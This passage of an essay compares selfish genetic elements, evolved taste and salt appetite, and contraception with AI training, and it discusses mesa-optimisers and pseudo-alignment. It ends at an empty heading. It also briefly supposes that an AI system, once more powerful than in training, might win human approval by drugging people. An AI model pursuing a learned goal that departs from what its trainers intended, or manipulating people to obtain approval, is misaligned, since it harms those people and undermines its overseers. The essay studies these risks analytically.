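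In 1980, two papers in *Nature* argued that some DNA can spread without benefiting the organism. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, credit those papers with bringing the idea to a wide scientific audience and say that Williams and Dawkins inspired them.

In cancer the competition is between cells. A cell that divides when it should not leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants can kill the body. Yudkowsky concludes that large animals can exist only because they have strong mechanisms for preventing evolution among their own cells. Unlike a driving gene, a tumour almost always dies with its host, so each cancer has to start afresh and can improve only within one lifetime. By contrast, the t haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

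### The parliament of genes

Genes elsewhere in the genome get no extra copies from a driver, but they share the harm if it damages the body. An allele that disables the driver can therefore spread. Hamilton noticed that for a driving Y this follows from Fisher's argument. In the worked example above, the generation after the tenth is 4% female, so a daughter has about 22 times as many children as a son. A male carrier with a suppressor on one of his ordinary chromosomes has daughters as well as sons, and so has about eleven times as many grandchildren as a carrier without the suppressor, who has only sons.

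When a few genes distort inheritance in their own favour, most of the genome loses, so a mutation that suppresses the distortion has many more places to arise than one that helps it. The biologist Egbert Leigh called the genes that share an interest in suppressing such distortion a "parliament of genes".

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a model. They consider a distorter, a gene that gains copies by shifting some trait of its carrier away from the value that is best for the carrier. An example is a gene that skews the sex ratio of the carrier's young. The distorter spreads from a low frequency if

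c < t(1 − c)

where c is the fraction of its offspring that the carrier loses, and t measures the bias in inheritance, such that the gene reaches (1 + t)/2 of the young. Suppose the gene reaches 80% of them, so that t is 0.6, and costs its carrier a fifth of its offspring. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, well above 0.2, and the gene spreads.

A suppressor spreads if it reduces its carrier's offspring by less than the distortion does. One that reduces offspring by 5% would spread against this distorter, which would then lose its advantage and disappear. The same suppressor would not spread against a distorter that reduced offspring by only 3%, but that distorter would also do little harm. Distorters tend not to stay this weak, because selection among them usually favours stronger ones, which are more likely to do enough harm for a suppressor to spread.

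Scott and West also calculated how much distortion to expect over long periods, when new distorters and suppressors keep arising. If both arise at the same rate per gene, the average is

kθ / (1 − θ)

where k is the strength of an unsuppressed distorter and θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the total. There are then 24 genes that could produce a suppressor for every one that could produce a distorter, and the average distortion is about 4% of full strength. The result depends on θ being small. If half of the genome gained, the same formula would give distortion at full strength all the time.

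Some natural cases fit the model closely. The suppressor of *Dox* in the table is a modified copy of *Dox*. It produces small RNA molecules that lead the cell to destroy *Dox*'s messenger RNA, which probably barely reduces the fly's fitness. Price and colleagues describe another driver in the same species, called *Paris*, that has spread out of south-east Africa over two decades. Populations became strongly female wherever it arrived, but suppressors followed and restored the normal sex ratio within a few years. In laboratory work on artificial drivers, resistance has appeared in as little as one generation.

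Other drivers have gone unsuppressed for a long time. Biologists have studied SR in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* since the 1930s, and the driver is more than a million years old, but nobody has found a suppressor. Price and colleagues say the same of the t haplotype. They speculate that repeated rounds of suppression and escape may have made SR so complicated that no single mutation can stop it. The evidence from *Aedes* is mixed. Resistance is common where the driver occurs, but Shin and colleagues note that tolerance evolved quickly in some studies and not at all in long-running cage populations.

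Scott and West's model also excludes some drivers by design. It leaves out genes that gain only by disabling rival sperm, a group that seems to include the t haplotype. Their result explains why animals still look well designed despite conflict between genes, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the genome will suppress any particular driver.

### Whether a neural network has competing alleles

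Although *Evolving to Extinction* does not discuss AI, people take from it that parts of a system that spread at the expense of the whole may not serve the system's designer either, and that selecting good systems may not remove those parts. For example, a breeder who wanted large litters and paired each female with one male could miss the t haplotype for some time, because a male carrier's litters are normal in size unless the female is also a carrier.

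For this to happen in a neural network, some part of the network would have to gain from something other than the performance of the whole. Ordinary training on a single measure of error (the loss) doesn't seem to allow that. Gradient descent changes each parameter by

Δθ = −η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter (not the fraction of the genome in the previous section), L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises. Every parameter therefore changes according to its effect on the same loss, and the training rule has no term for a parameter's own success. A driver, by contrast, can raise its own fitness while the animal's number of offspring falls.

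A parameter also has no rivals in the way an allele does, because it has only one value at a time, which training changes. Alleles are alternative versions of the same gene, each present in some share of a population.

Larger parts of a network do compete in a looser sense. When two groups of parameters can both reduce the same error, the first to do so leaves less error, and the other receives smaller adjustments. The part that learns fastest can then prevent another from developing that would have worked better in new situations. But a part succeeds by lowering the loss, rather than by disabling sperm as the t haplotype does. If the result disappoints the designer, the loss probably left out something the designer cared about, as a count of adult beetles leaves out why the number is low.

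Parts of a model that do not affect the loss can also survive, since changing them would not reduce it. They resemble harmless stretches of DNA more than driving genes, because nothing makes them spread.

Writers on LessWrong have discussed a possible exception, a learned component that persists because it influences the training that would otherwise change it. The component would need a way to survive that did not depend on reducing the loss. It might find one in training where the network's own behaviour determines what data it sees next. Even there, the component would have to produce the right behaviour at the right moments, whereas a driving gene needs only a chemical effect on sperm. Driving genes are therefore weak evidence that a single network, trained on one loss, contains parts that benefit at the network's expense.

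## Taste for sugar and salt, and how genes steer a brain by proxies

A driving gene gains extra copies inside the body that carries it, while sperm are forming. Most genes gain copies only through what an animal does over months or years. Much of the animal's success depends on facts that change too quickly for natural selection to track, such as which tree has nuts this autumn. Animals have to learn these facts, and learning requires some signal of success. In three essays from November 2007, Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced signals that quickly follow behaviour but are only distantly connected to reproduction, and that when brains evolved the ability to plan, they planned to obtain those signals.

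### From a nut to a litter

*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* begins by arguing that a simple helpful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a species, and complicated machinery takes thousands or even millions. Individual nut trees don't last that long, so natural selection can't equip squirrels with a map of them, but a squirrel's brain can learn where a tree stands by looking. However, brains like these learn only within narrow domains. Flying squirrels evolved the ability to glide, but no squirrel could have worked out how to build a glider.

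Eating a nut in autumn may help a male squirrel have more young the next year. He digests the nut, stores some of its energy as fat, survives the winter on that fat and mates, and the female gives birth to young that carry half his genes. Yudkowsky thinks that only humans can follow a chain of causes that long. The best animal planning he cites is an experiment in which chimpanzees saw a series of five transparent boxes, each holding the key to the next, with food in the last. They learned to choose the key that started this series over one that started a series leading nowhere. A reader suggested that crows, dolphins and octopuses could do the same, but the series of boxes is still far simpler than the chain of causes from eating a nut to having young.

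Natural selection works without anyone foreseeing that path. If squirrels that like nuts leave more young, for whatever reason, the alleles behind the liking spread. Yudkowsky says the liking usually takes the form of reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats actions similar to those that brought a reward before. This requires a sensor for something good, such as calories in the stomach; a way of judging which foods taste alike; and a mechanism that strengthens the urge to eat those foods again.

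Yudkowsky argues that if offspring were the reward, an animal would take too long to lose its taste for foods that stopped helping it reproduce. Suppose a squirrel eats 50 things a day for 100 days before winter. A sensor in its gut would give it feedback thousands of times while it could still change its diet, whereas a sensor that responded to births would give it feedback once, in spring, with nothing to show which of the 5,000 items had helped.

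The brain learns which foods lead to the signal and can revise what it has learned within a day, but it never learns that the signal leads to offspring. That connection exists only because ancestors with the same wiring had more offspring, and if the connection fails, only further selection can change the wiring.

Further selection is slow. An allele that weakens the taste for sugar, with the same 1% starting share and 1% advantage as the allele in the first worked example, would need 460 generations to reach half the population. For humans, that is more than 11,000 years. Over two centuries, roughly the time since sugar became cheap in Europe, its share would rise from 1% to 1.08%.

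Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give much the same account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of advanced AI. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, adds examples of how narrow the resulting drives can be. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it.

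### What a taste bud is for

The title of *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In a 1992 chapter, "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", they wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that natural selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in.

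Yudkowsky uses a screwdriver to illustrate the idea. People say its purpose is to turn screws, as if the purpose were a property of the metal. He distinguishes four things that this way of talking conflates, then does the same for a taste bud.

| | Screwdriver | Taste bud |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A designer who imagined it turning a screw | Many generations of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children |
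| Shape | A handle and a blade | A molecular sensor connected to reward circuits in the brain |
| Consequence | It turns a screw, or slips and cuts a hand | In a rich country today, more chocolate, more weight and perhaps fewer children |
| Meaning | Whatever use someone has in mind for it | Whatever the eater makes of the pleasure |

The shape of a sugar sensor doesn't show why it evolved or what effect it has now. For most of human history, the difference between past benefit and present effect hardly mattered, because liking sugar led people to fruit, and fruit helped them to have children, as it had helped their ancestors. The sensor has the same shape and sends the same signal as it did 50,000 years ago, but when the sugar is in ice cream, acting on that signal may do harm.

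Yudkowsky gives no data for the last step, from overeating to having fewer children, but he needs only the weaker claim that a food doesn't lose its taste when it stops doing any good. The LessWrong Wiki illustrates this by pointing out that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

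Yudkowsky calls ice cream a superstimulus, something that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. The idea comes from research on animal behaviour, which found that some birds preferred sitting on oversized dummy eggs to sitting on their own. He writes that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. This is wrong if each ingredient is considered separately, since honey has far more sugar and animal fat has far more fat. The combination is new, and so is how cheap and easy it is to get.

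### Why there is no inborn wish for fitness

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes a creature whose brain simply wants its genes copied, which might seem the obvious design if selection favours whatever gets genes copied. The creature would eat because it had worked out that food leads to descendants, and it would give up sweets as soon as they interfered with that goal. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle, whereas Tooby and Cosmides thought that a goal like having as many offspring as possible was probably impossible to build into any computational system.

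Some people have told Yudkowsky that an animal with no separate drive to eat would starve. He replies that it would eat if it wanted descendants and knew it had to eat to have them. He makes the same argument about curiosity, saying that a creature would investigate if it knew that idle investigation is often useful.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not produce a creature that wants inclusive fitness partly because none of our ancestors had the concept. Biologists have understood natural selection for less than two centuries and inclusive fitness for only a few decades. Even a creature that somehow wanted inclusive fitness would have pursued it badly without knowing, for example, when returning a favour would help spread its genes.

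A programmer could get around this by supplying the concept and a library of useful facts, then deleting hunger and the other drives. Evolution can't rewrite a whole design this way, just as it can't turn the human retina around.

Animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. By the time human ancestors could, their brains already had working signals for food, sex, status and much else. Using planning to get more of these rewards took a fairly simple change, whereas building a brain around fitness would have meant starting again.

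Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". The word "godshatter" comes from a novel by Vernor Vinge, in which fragments of a godlike mind lodge in a human one. Yudkowsky is glad about the outcome because the shards include love, music and curiosity. But the image of a single desire breaking apart is misleading in the same way as the image of the idiot god, because natural selection has no desires.

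His point about the missing concept explains only why nobody was born wanting inclusive fitness in Hamilton's exact sense. Any hunter-gatherer could have understood the idea of having as many surviving grandchildren as possible. People probably lack an overwhelming wish for that because it would have added little. As long as sex reliably led to children, people who wanted sex and loved their children reproduced nearly as successfully without it.

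### Ice cream, bear fat and sucralose

The 2007 essays explain human tastes after the fact. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the same material to argue that even someone who knows exactly what a mind's training rewarded can't predict what that mind will like best once it can invent new things.

*I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) recounts an argument about aliens who study human evolution. The aliens know that human taste evolved under selection for food that supplies energy, so they would expect people to want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but people buy ice cream instead.

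Sucralose, an artificial sweetener hundreds of times sweeter than sugar, takes the argument further because it supplies almost no energy. Ice cream at least contains what the aliens expected humans to seek. Humans evolved under selection for finding energy, yet they now buy sweetness without it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that can make whatever it prefers may similarly make something as far from its training objective as sucralose is from a meal.

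The blogger who wrote the bear-fat piece made the dish and served it to others. Of the six who said how it compared with ice cream, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one had no preference. This is weak evidence, because the tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, it was new to them, and they were comparing it with ice cream from memory.

The comments on the LessWrong version, *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point*, are more useful than the tasting. One reader defended the original argument on the grounds that shops still sell ice cream, so knowing what people enjoy isn't enough to predict what they will mass-produce. Another replied that ice cream isn't hard to predict if one thinks about supply, because people will get their fat as cream from domesticated grazing animals rather than from bears, and their sugar from plants rather than bees.

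Another, more damaging reply is that people might enjoy bear fat just as much and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. If so, a richer and more capable humanity might come closer to the aliens' prediction. The book's argument depends on the opposite, that a mind becomes harder to predict as its options increase.

Ice cream is a weak example, because aliens who understood the human tongue would have got the general recipe right and missed only details, such as the cold. Sucralose is a better one, because it fails the original criterion altogether, but it would surprise only an observer who knew the criterion and not the mechanism. A chemist who knew that sweet receptors respond to a molecule's structure, not its energy, could have guessed that some molecule would fit the receptor and supply no energy. The more one knows about how a trained mind works, the better one can predict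 its favourites. AI engineers know the training objective exactly but the inside of the network rather poorly, so for now they are closer to the observer who knew only the criterion than to the chemist.

Sucralose also shows a difference between the 2007 essays. *Adaptation-Executers* places the reward on the tongue, while *Protein Reinforcement* places it in the stomach, where a sensor detects calories, and the brain then learns which tastes predict them. If the stomach's signal were the only reward, people would gradually lose interest in sucralose, because its sweetness predicts no calories. People keep buying it, which suggests that sweetness is rewarding in itself, at least to some degree. To predict which imitations will succeed, one therefore has to know what the sensor detects, not only that humans evolved to like calories.

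### Executing and maximising

In the comments under *Adaptation-Executers*, one reader argued that the essay confuses how a system works with why it behaves as it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, maximises the value of its position by executing instructions. The reader argued that animals likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, someone who overeats in a world of cheap ice cream still has the same goal but has mistaken expectations, like a chess program that can't look far enough ahead.

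The reader was right that both descriptions can be true of one system. Biologists often predict behaviour well by treating animals as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Other readers replied that Deep Blue calculates the value of its position, whereas no animal calculates its fitness, and that if people who deliberately have no children are also maximising expected fitness, the theory is compatible with almost any behaviour. The first reader answered that organisms can fail to maximise fitness because of injury, disease or misconceptions, and that such failures don't make the theory empty.

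The chess program is a better example than either side recognised. Such a program maximises a score that its programmers wrote as a proxy for winning, based on things like the number and placement of the pieces. In one variant of chess, the player who loses all their pieces wins. A standard program playing this variant would hold on to its pieces and lose. It would be executing instructions and maximising its score, but it would not be maximising its chance of winning. Anyone who says that a system maximises therefore has to say what it maximises, and can find out by testing it in situations where maximising each candidate quantity would require different actions.

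Someone who wanted reproductive fitness and was mistaken about ice cream would stop wanting it on learning that it reduced the number of their descendants. People who learn that sugary food is bad for them generally go on liking it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* concedes that knowledge of nutrition sometimes overrides taste, but people who eat less sugar usually do so to be healthy or attractive, not to have more grandchildren.

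In an environment like the ancestral one, the two descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour, so a biologist loses little by calling an animal a fitness-maximiser. Their predictions differ in a new environment, which matters for an AI system that engineers train in one setting and use in another.

### Rats that sought out salt

The appetite for salt is a more discriminating inborn signal than the taste for sugar. Krause and Sakai (2007), in *Richter and Sodium Appetite*, recount how the American biologist Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands and found that their survival depended on eating more salt. The rats had an inborn mechanism that responded to the salt shortage.

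Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether such a shortage could change a rat's response to something it had learned to avoid. They used twelve female rats that had never been short of salt. Whenever a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, a tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

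The rats quickly learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats two injections that made their bodies respond as they would to a severe lack of sodium. The next day the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar water.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although the strong solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They responded to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

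When the rats then tasted the 9% solution again, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do with food they like. They did this 40 times as often as on any day before the injections. Once their sodium had returned to normal a few days later, the salt lever no longer attracted them, though they had not tasted the solution in the meantime.

If an animal's desire for a cue depends only on the rewards it has received in the past, the rats should have needed to taste the salt in their new state before they wanted the lever. Robinson and Berridge propose instead that the brain recalculates the value of a cue each time it appears. In a slightly simplified form, their formula is

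V = r + log κ + γV′

where V is how strongly the cue attracts the rat, r is the value the rat has learned from experience, and κ represents the current state of its body. V′ is the value of what comes next, and γ is a number below one that discounts it. In a normal state κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value stands. If r is −2 and nothing else follows, a κ of 20 raises V to about +1. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because it would turn −2 into −40 and make the rat avoid the lever even more.

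The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why it was so selective. If the shortage raised κ for every cue, the rats should have become more interested in the other levers too. Robinson and Berridge infer that the rats remembered the salty taste separately from how unpleasant it had been.

### How inborn wiring could reach a learned idea

No ancestor of these rats had seen a lever appear before salt, so no gene could have wired a response to it. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to control future AI systems, asked how an inborn need could still attach to the right learned idea. He saw this as a working case of inner alignment because the genome had, in effect, installed the goal of seeking salt when the rats were short of it.

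In his explanation, one part of the brain learns a model of the world from scratch, so the genome can't specify which pattern of activity will stand for the lever. A second part receives the tongue's salt signal, learns which patterns tend to come just before it, and then responds whenever those patterns occur, including when the rat only expects or remembers salt. An inborn circuit combines this response with the level of sodium in the body, and if the rat is short of salt, the circuit makes the thought of salt rewarding.

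On this account, the genome has to provide only the salt sensor, a way of detecting a shortage, and the wiring that connects them to the parts of the brain that learn from experience. Byrnes considered two other ways the inborn circuit might detect a thought about salt, including one in which the brain learns to report such thoughts in exchange for reward, but he preferred this explanation. He suggested that AI programmers could try something similar by training a component to recognise what a system is thinking about from its internal activity, then rewarding the system for thinking about the right things, though he did not claim to know whether this was a good idea.

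Byrnes has since marked the post as deprecated. In the most important correction, he now thinks that the prospect of salt made the rats act vigorously on whatever had their attention, which happened to be the lever. He had called their nibbling a foresighted plan, but it was pointless because the lever never delivered anything in response.

His replacement post, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), compares the result with an experiment that seems to contradict it. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when thirsty, with both devices disconnected. The rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar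 water would quench their thirst.

Byrnes suspects that timing mostly explains the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Some evidence supports this. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but were reluctant to open the flap in front of the food, so fullness affected the last step more than the earlier one.

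An older salt experiment suggests the same thing. Caged rats learned that one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some of them, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and for others it opened the plain one. When short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes thinks they associated salt with being in the cage, not with pressing the lever, so the shortage made them generally eager without directing them to the action that had produced salt.

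Earlier learning could also explain the original result. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times, and ordinary feed probably tastes a little salty, so they could have learned that salt is good in that state and generalised from that. Similarly, when experimenters diluted sugar water enough, thirsty rats pursued it without any special experience, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk all their lives. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely for salt, but he has not ruled it out.

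Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a study of dopamine neurons in rats, describes salt as the only food known to be either punishing or rewarding depending on the state of the body. Zhang (2026), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence*, notes that low concentrations of salt activate receptors specific to sodium, while high concentrations also activate the pathways for bitter and sour tastes. Wild animals often run short of sodium, so natural selection had many chances to favour wiring that responds differently to a shortage than to a surplus. A lifelong surplus of calories was probably much rarer, and the taste for sugar includes no comparable protection against it.

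Yudkowsky objected to Byrnes's claim that the genome had successfully installed a goal. He wrote that evolution selected rats for inclusive genetic fitness, but the rats ended up with no concept of it, only complicated machinery that happens to make salt attractive at the right times. He suggested that the goal looks simple to people because they have similar machinery.

Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky were using different analogies for AI training. Yudkowsky was comparing it to evolution acting on the whole brain. Byrnes expected programmers to write a learning algorithm by hand, along with signals to steer it, so their role would be like that of the genome. On that analogy, the useful question is whether the inborn parts of a brain can direct the learning parts toward a particular aim, and they apparently can for salt.

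Neither of them thinks that a rat wants fitness, and the salt experiment is not evidence that evolution could easily have made it do so. According to Byrnes, the circuit works because the rat's tongue has a salt receptor, which reliably labels salt whenever the rat tastes it. Rats have no such receptor for inclusive fitness. To steer an AI system toward honesty by the same method, an engineer would first need an equally reliable way to label honesty.

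## Contraception and the argument about inner goals

People want sex, which used to lead to descendants, but they have no inborn sense of inclusive genetic fitness like the one rats have for salt. Contraception lets people have sex without having descendants, and it has become the standard example in an argument that AI systems may not pursue the objectives engineers train them on.

### The premises

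The argument usually runs like this:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for instance, knowing that they will have fewer descendants.
3. Training an AI system is like natural selection in the ways that matter here.
4. Therefore an AI system need not pursue the objective that engineers trained it on.

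People often leave out the comparison with training, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Kaj Sotala states the argument without it in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), then attacks the other two premises. The blogger dynomight sets out a common version in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, in which evolution is "trying" to make people maximise fitness, birth rates fall, and "evolution failed". Without the word "trying", the point is that alleles became common because of their effects on reproduction, and people who carry those alleles now knowingly reproduce less than they could.

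The words "need not" cause more confusion. Some readers take the conclusion to mean that nobody should assume training will instil the intended goal. Others take it to mean that training will fail to do so, which is a much stronger claim.

### Base and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made the argument more exact by defining what it means for a trained system to have a goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

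| Term | In machine learning | In the comparison with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | The learning algorithm, usually gradient descent | Natural selection |
| Base objective | The criterion the learning algorithm uses to choose between possible systems | Inclusive genetic fitness, roughly |
| Mesa-optimiser | A trained network that itself runs a search | A human brain |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion the network uses to choose between possible outputs | Whatever people want |

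The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Contraception is supposed to illustrate an inner problem. Wade's beetles illustrate an outer one if the aim was restraint.

Some systems have no mesa-objective. A plant follows ready-made rules without searching for anything, and Hubinger and colleagues think the same is generally true of image classifiers.

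Where a mesa-objective does exist, the programmers didn't write it. Training keeps whatever goal happened to produce good scores, and more than one goal may do that. Suppose a program learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective is

O_base = 1 if the program reaches a door, 0 otherwise

and another possible goal is

O_alt = 1 if the program reaches something red, 0 otherwise

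In the training mazes, aiming for doors and aiming for red things always give the same score, so neither goal has an advantage. Then someone puts the program in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it learned to aim for doors, it still scores 1, but if it learned to aim for red things, it goes just as skilfully to a red object and scores 0. Hubinger and colleagues call a program that aims for red things pseudo-aligned, because its goal agreed with the base objective in training but doesn't everywhere.

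"Risks from Learned Optimization" relies on evolution for only a small part of its argument. The paper uses evolution to explain its terms, and gives the decision not to have children as a possible example of a mismatch between human goals and reproductive success. In a footnote, it grants that the biology is more complicated, says the comparison is not expected to survive intense scrutiny, and calls it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

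If brains search for ways to get what people want, and people don't want inclusive fitness, then at least one optimising process has produced an optimiser with a different objective. That one case is enough for an existence proof that the mismatch is possible. But one species isn't enough to establish how often the mismatch happens or which features of the process caused it. Hubinger and colleagues address those questions with separate arguments about training tasks and learning algorithms. They also acknowledge assuming that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, and say that this assumption needs more work.

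### How people behave

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second premise in *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Birth rates are also falling. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the number needed for a population to replace itself.

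Falling birth rates are the weakest evidence on this list, because selection doesn't depend on the average number of children. The argument has to be that individuals who could raise more children choose not to. Egg banks aren't very good evidence either, since donating eggs requires injections and a medical procedure, and most people would want payment for that whatever they felt about having descendants.

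Sperm banks are better evidence, because donating takes little effort and the donor doesn't have to raise the child. One commenter under Sotala's post pointed out that some donors have hundreds of children and differ from other men only in their unusual urge to have them. A man who knows what sperm banks do and plays video games instead of donating isn't mistaken about the effect on his descendants, as someone who overeats might conceivably be.

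Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most people love their children and that many plan their lives around having them, but deny that this amounts to wanting one's genes copied. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person keeps the same personality, becomes immune to all illness and stays healthy for longer. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would eventually accept it if it were cheap and reliable.

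A gene in George Williams's sense needn't be made of DNA, so the child's genes would survive if the new machinery stored the same information and passed it on. The example therefore counts against a wish to spread one's genes only if the treatment also destroys that information. Parents might still accept it, but the choice would be stranger than the supplement makes it sound, since the child's own children might no longer resemble the family. Fertility patients also provide some evidence for such a wish, because many want a child who is genetically theirs and turn to a donor only when that fails. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may really care about their genes.

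Soares has suggested a harsher test, in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would spread your particular genes most effectively. A person who wanted only inclusive fitness would consider this one of the best offers imaginable, but almost everyone else would be appalled.

People may refuse to be replaced simply because they don't want to die. Soares says that he would happily accept if the replacement pursued what he would want after fuller reflection, so he objects to the replacement's goal rather than to dying. Few other people would accept even that, so the offer is a poor test of what they want. His milder offer is a better test. Someone would remove your enjoyment of scenery and art and install a reasoning module that does everything the enjoyment once did for fitness, but more effectively. You would stay alive and be just as attractive to mates.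 Most people would probably still refuse, and they wouldn't base that decision on how many grandchildren they expected to have.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala thinks the argument goes wrong at its first premise. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and owns 100 moths. Of these, 36 carry two copies of an allele for paleness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two copies breed, along with 36 of those with one copy and 8 of those with none. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm.

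| Allele | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The average fitness is 8,000 / 200 = 40. By the rule for allele frequency, the pale allele's share therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 0.675. The breeder was optimising for pale moths. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness, because any trait the breeder liked would have had the higher fitness. The calculation is the same if birds remove the conspicuous moths instead.

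The favoured trait also keeps changing in nature. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot from factories made dark ones harder for birds to see, and pale ones took over again when the pollution cleared. In some bacteria, the favoured strain changes in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote do better, and then strains that make neither. By then the bacteria are no longer immune, so the strain that makes both has the advantage again.

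Sotala expects brains to pursue whatever selection actually favoured, such as looking after children or guarding against a partner's infidelity, and people still do. He concludes that there was never any reason to expect a brain that pursues inclusive fitness. He adds that an engineer who trains a network to classify pictures doesn't start rewarding wrong answers halfway through. He is cautious about drawing anything from the comparison, but thinks evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI system trained to care about human values would keep caring about them.

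That last step assumes that engineers can select for caring itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares believe engineers can't do this and have to train on outward signs instead, such as people's approval of what the system produces. Holding the criterion constant doesn't help if it is only a sign of what the engineers want, because a system with more power than it had in training might get people's approval by drugging them.

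### Small families before contraception

Yudkowsky has written that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness long after people took up farming, when a lot of new technology, including contraception, arrived in one fast burst. Sotala disputes this history.

His evidence comes mostly from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, for whom children are useful workers. A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so wanting sex was never enough to produce descendants. Parents also had to want the child, and they have always weighed children against other things.

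On this view, people still decide how many children to have in the same inborn way, and modern conditions merely tip the decision towards fewer. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had children or wanted them.

One commenter replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because by then the mother has already been through a dangerous pregnancy that used a lot of energy. Sotala answered that he hadn't meant to call them equivalent.

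A larger problem is that infanticide among foragers may sometimes have raised fitness. A mother who can carry only one small child from camp to camp may end up with more surviving children if she abandons a newborn than if she tries to keep two. The bird that lays four eggs instead of eight gains in the same way. Sotala is right that people limited their families long before the pill, but the contraception argument depends on whether those limits still serve reproduction, not on whether they are new. In rich countries they mostly don't, since a couple could usually raise several more healthy children than they have.

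### The argument in looser wording

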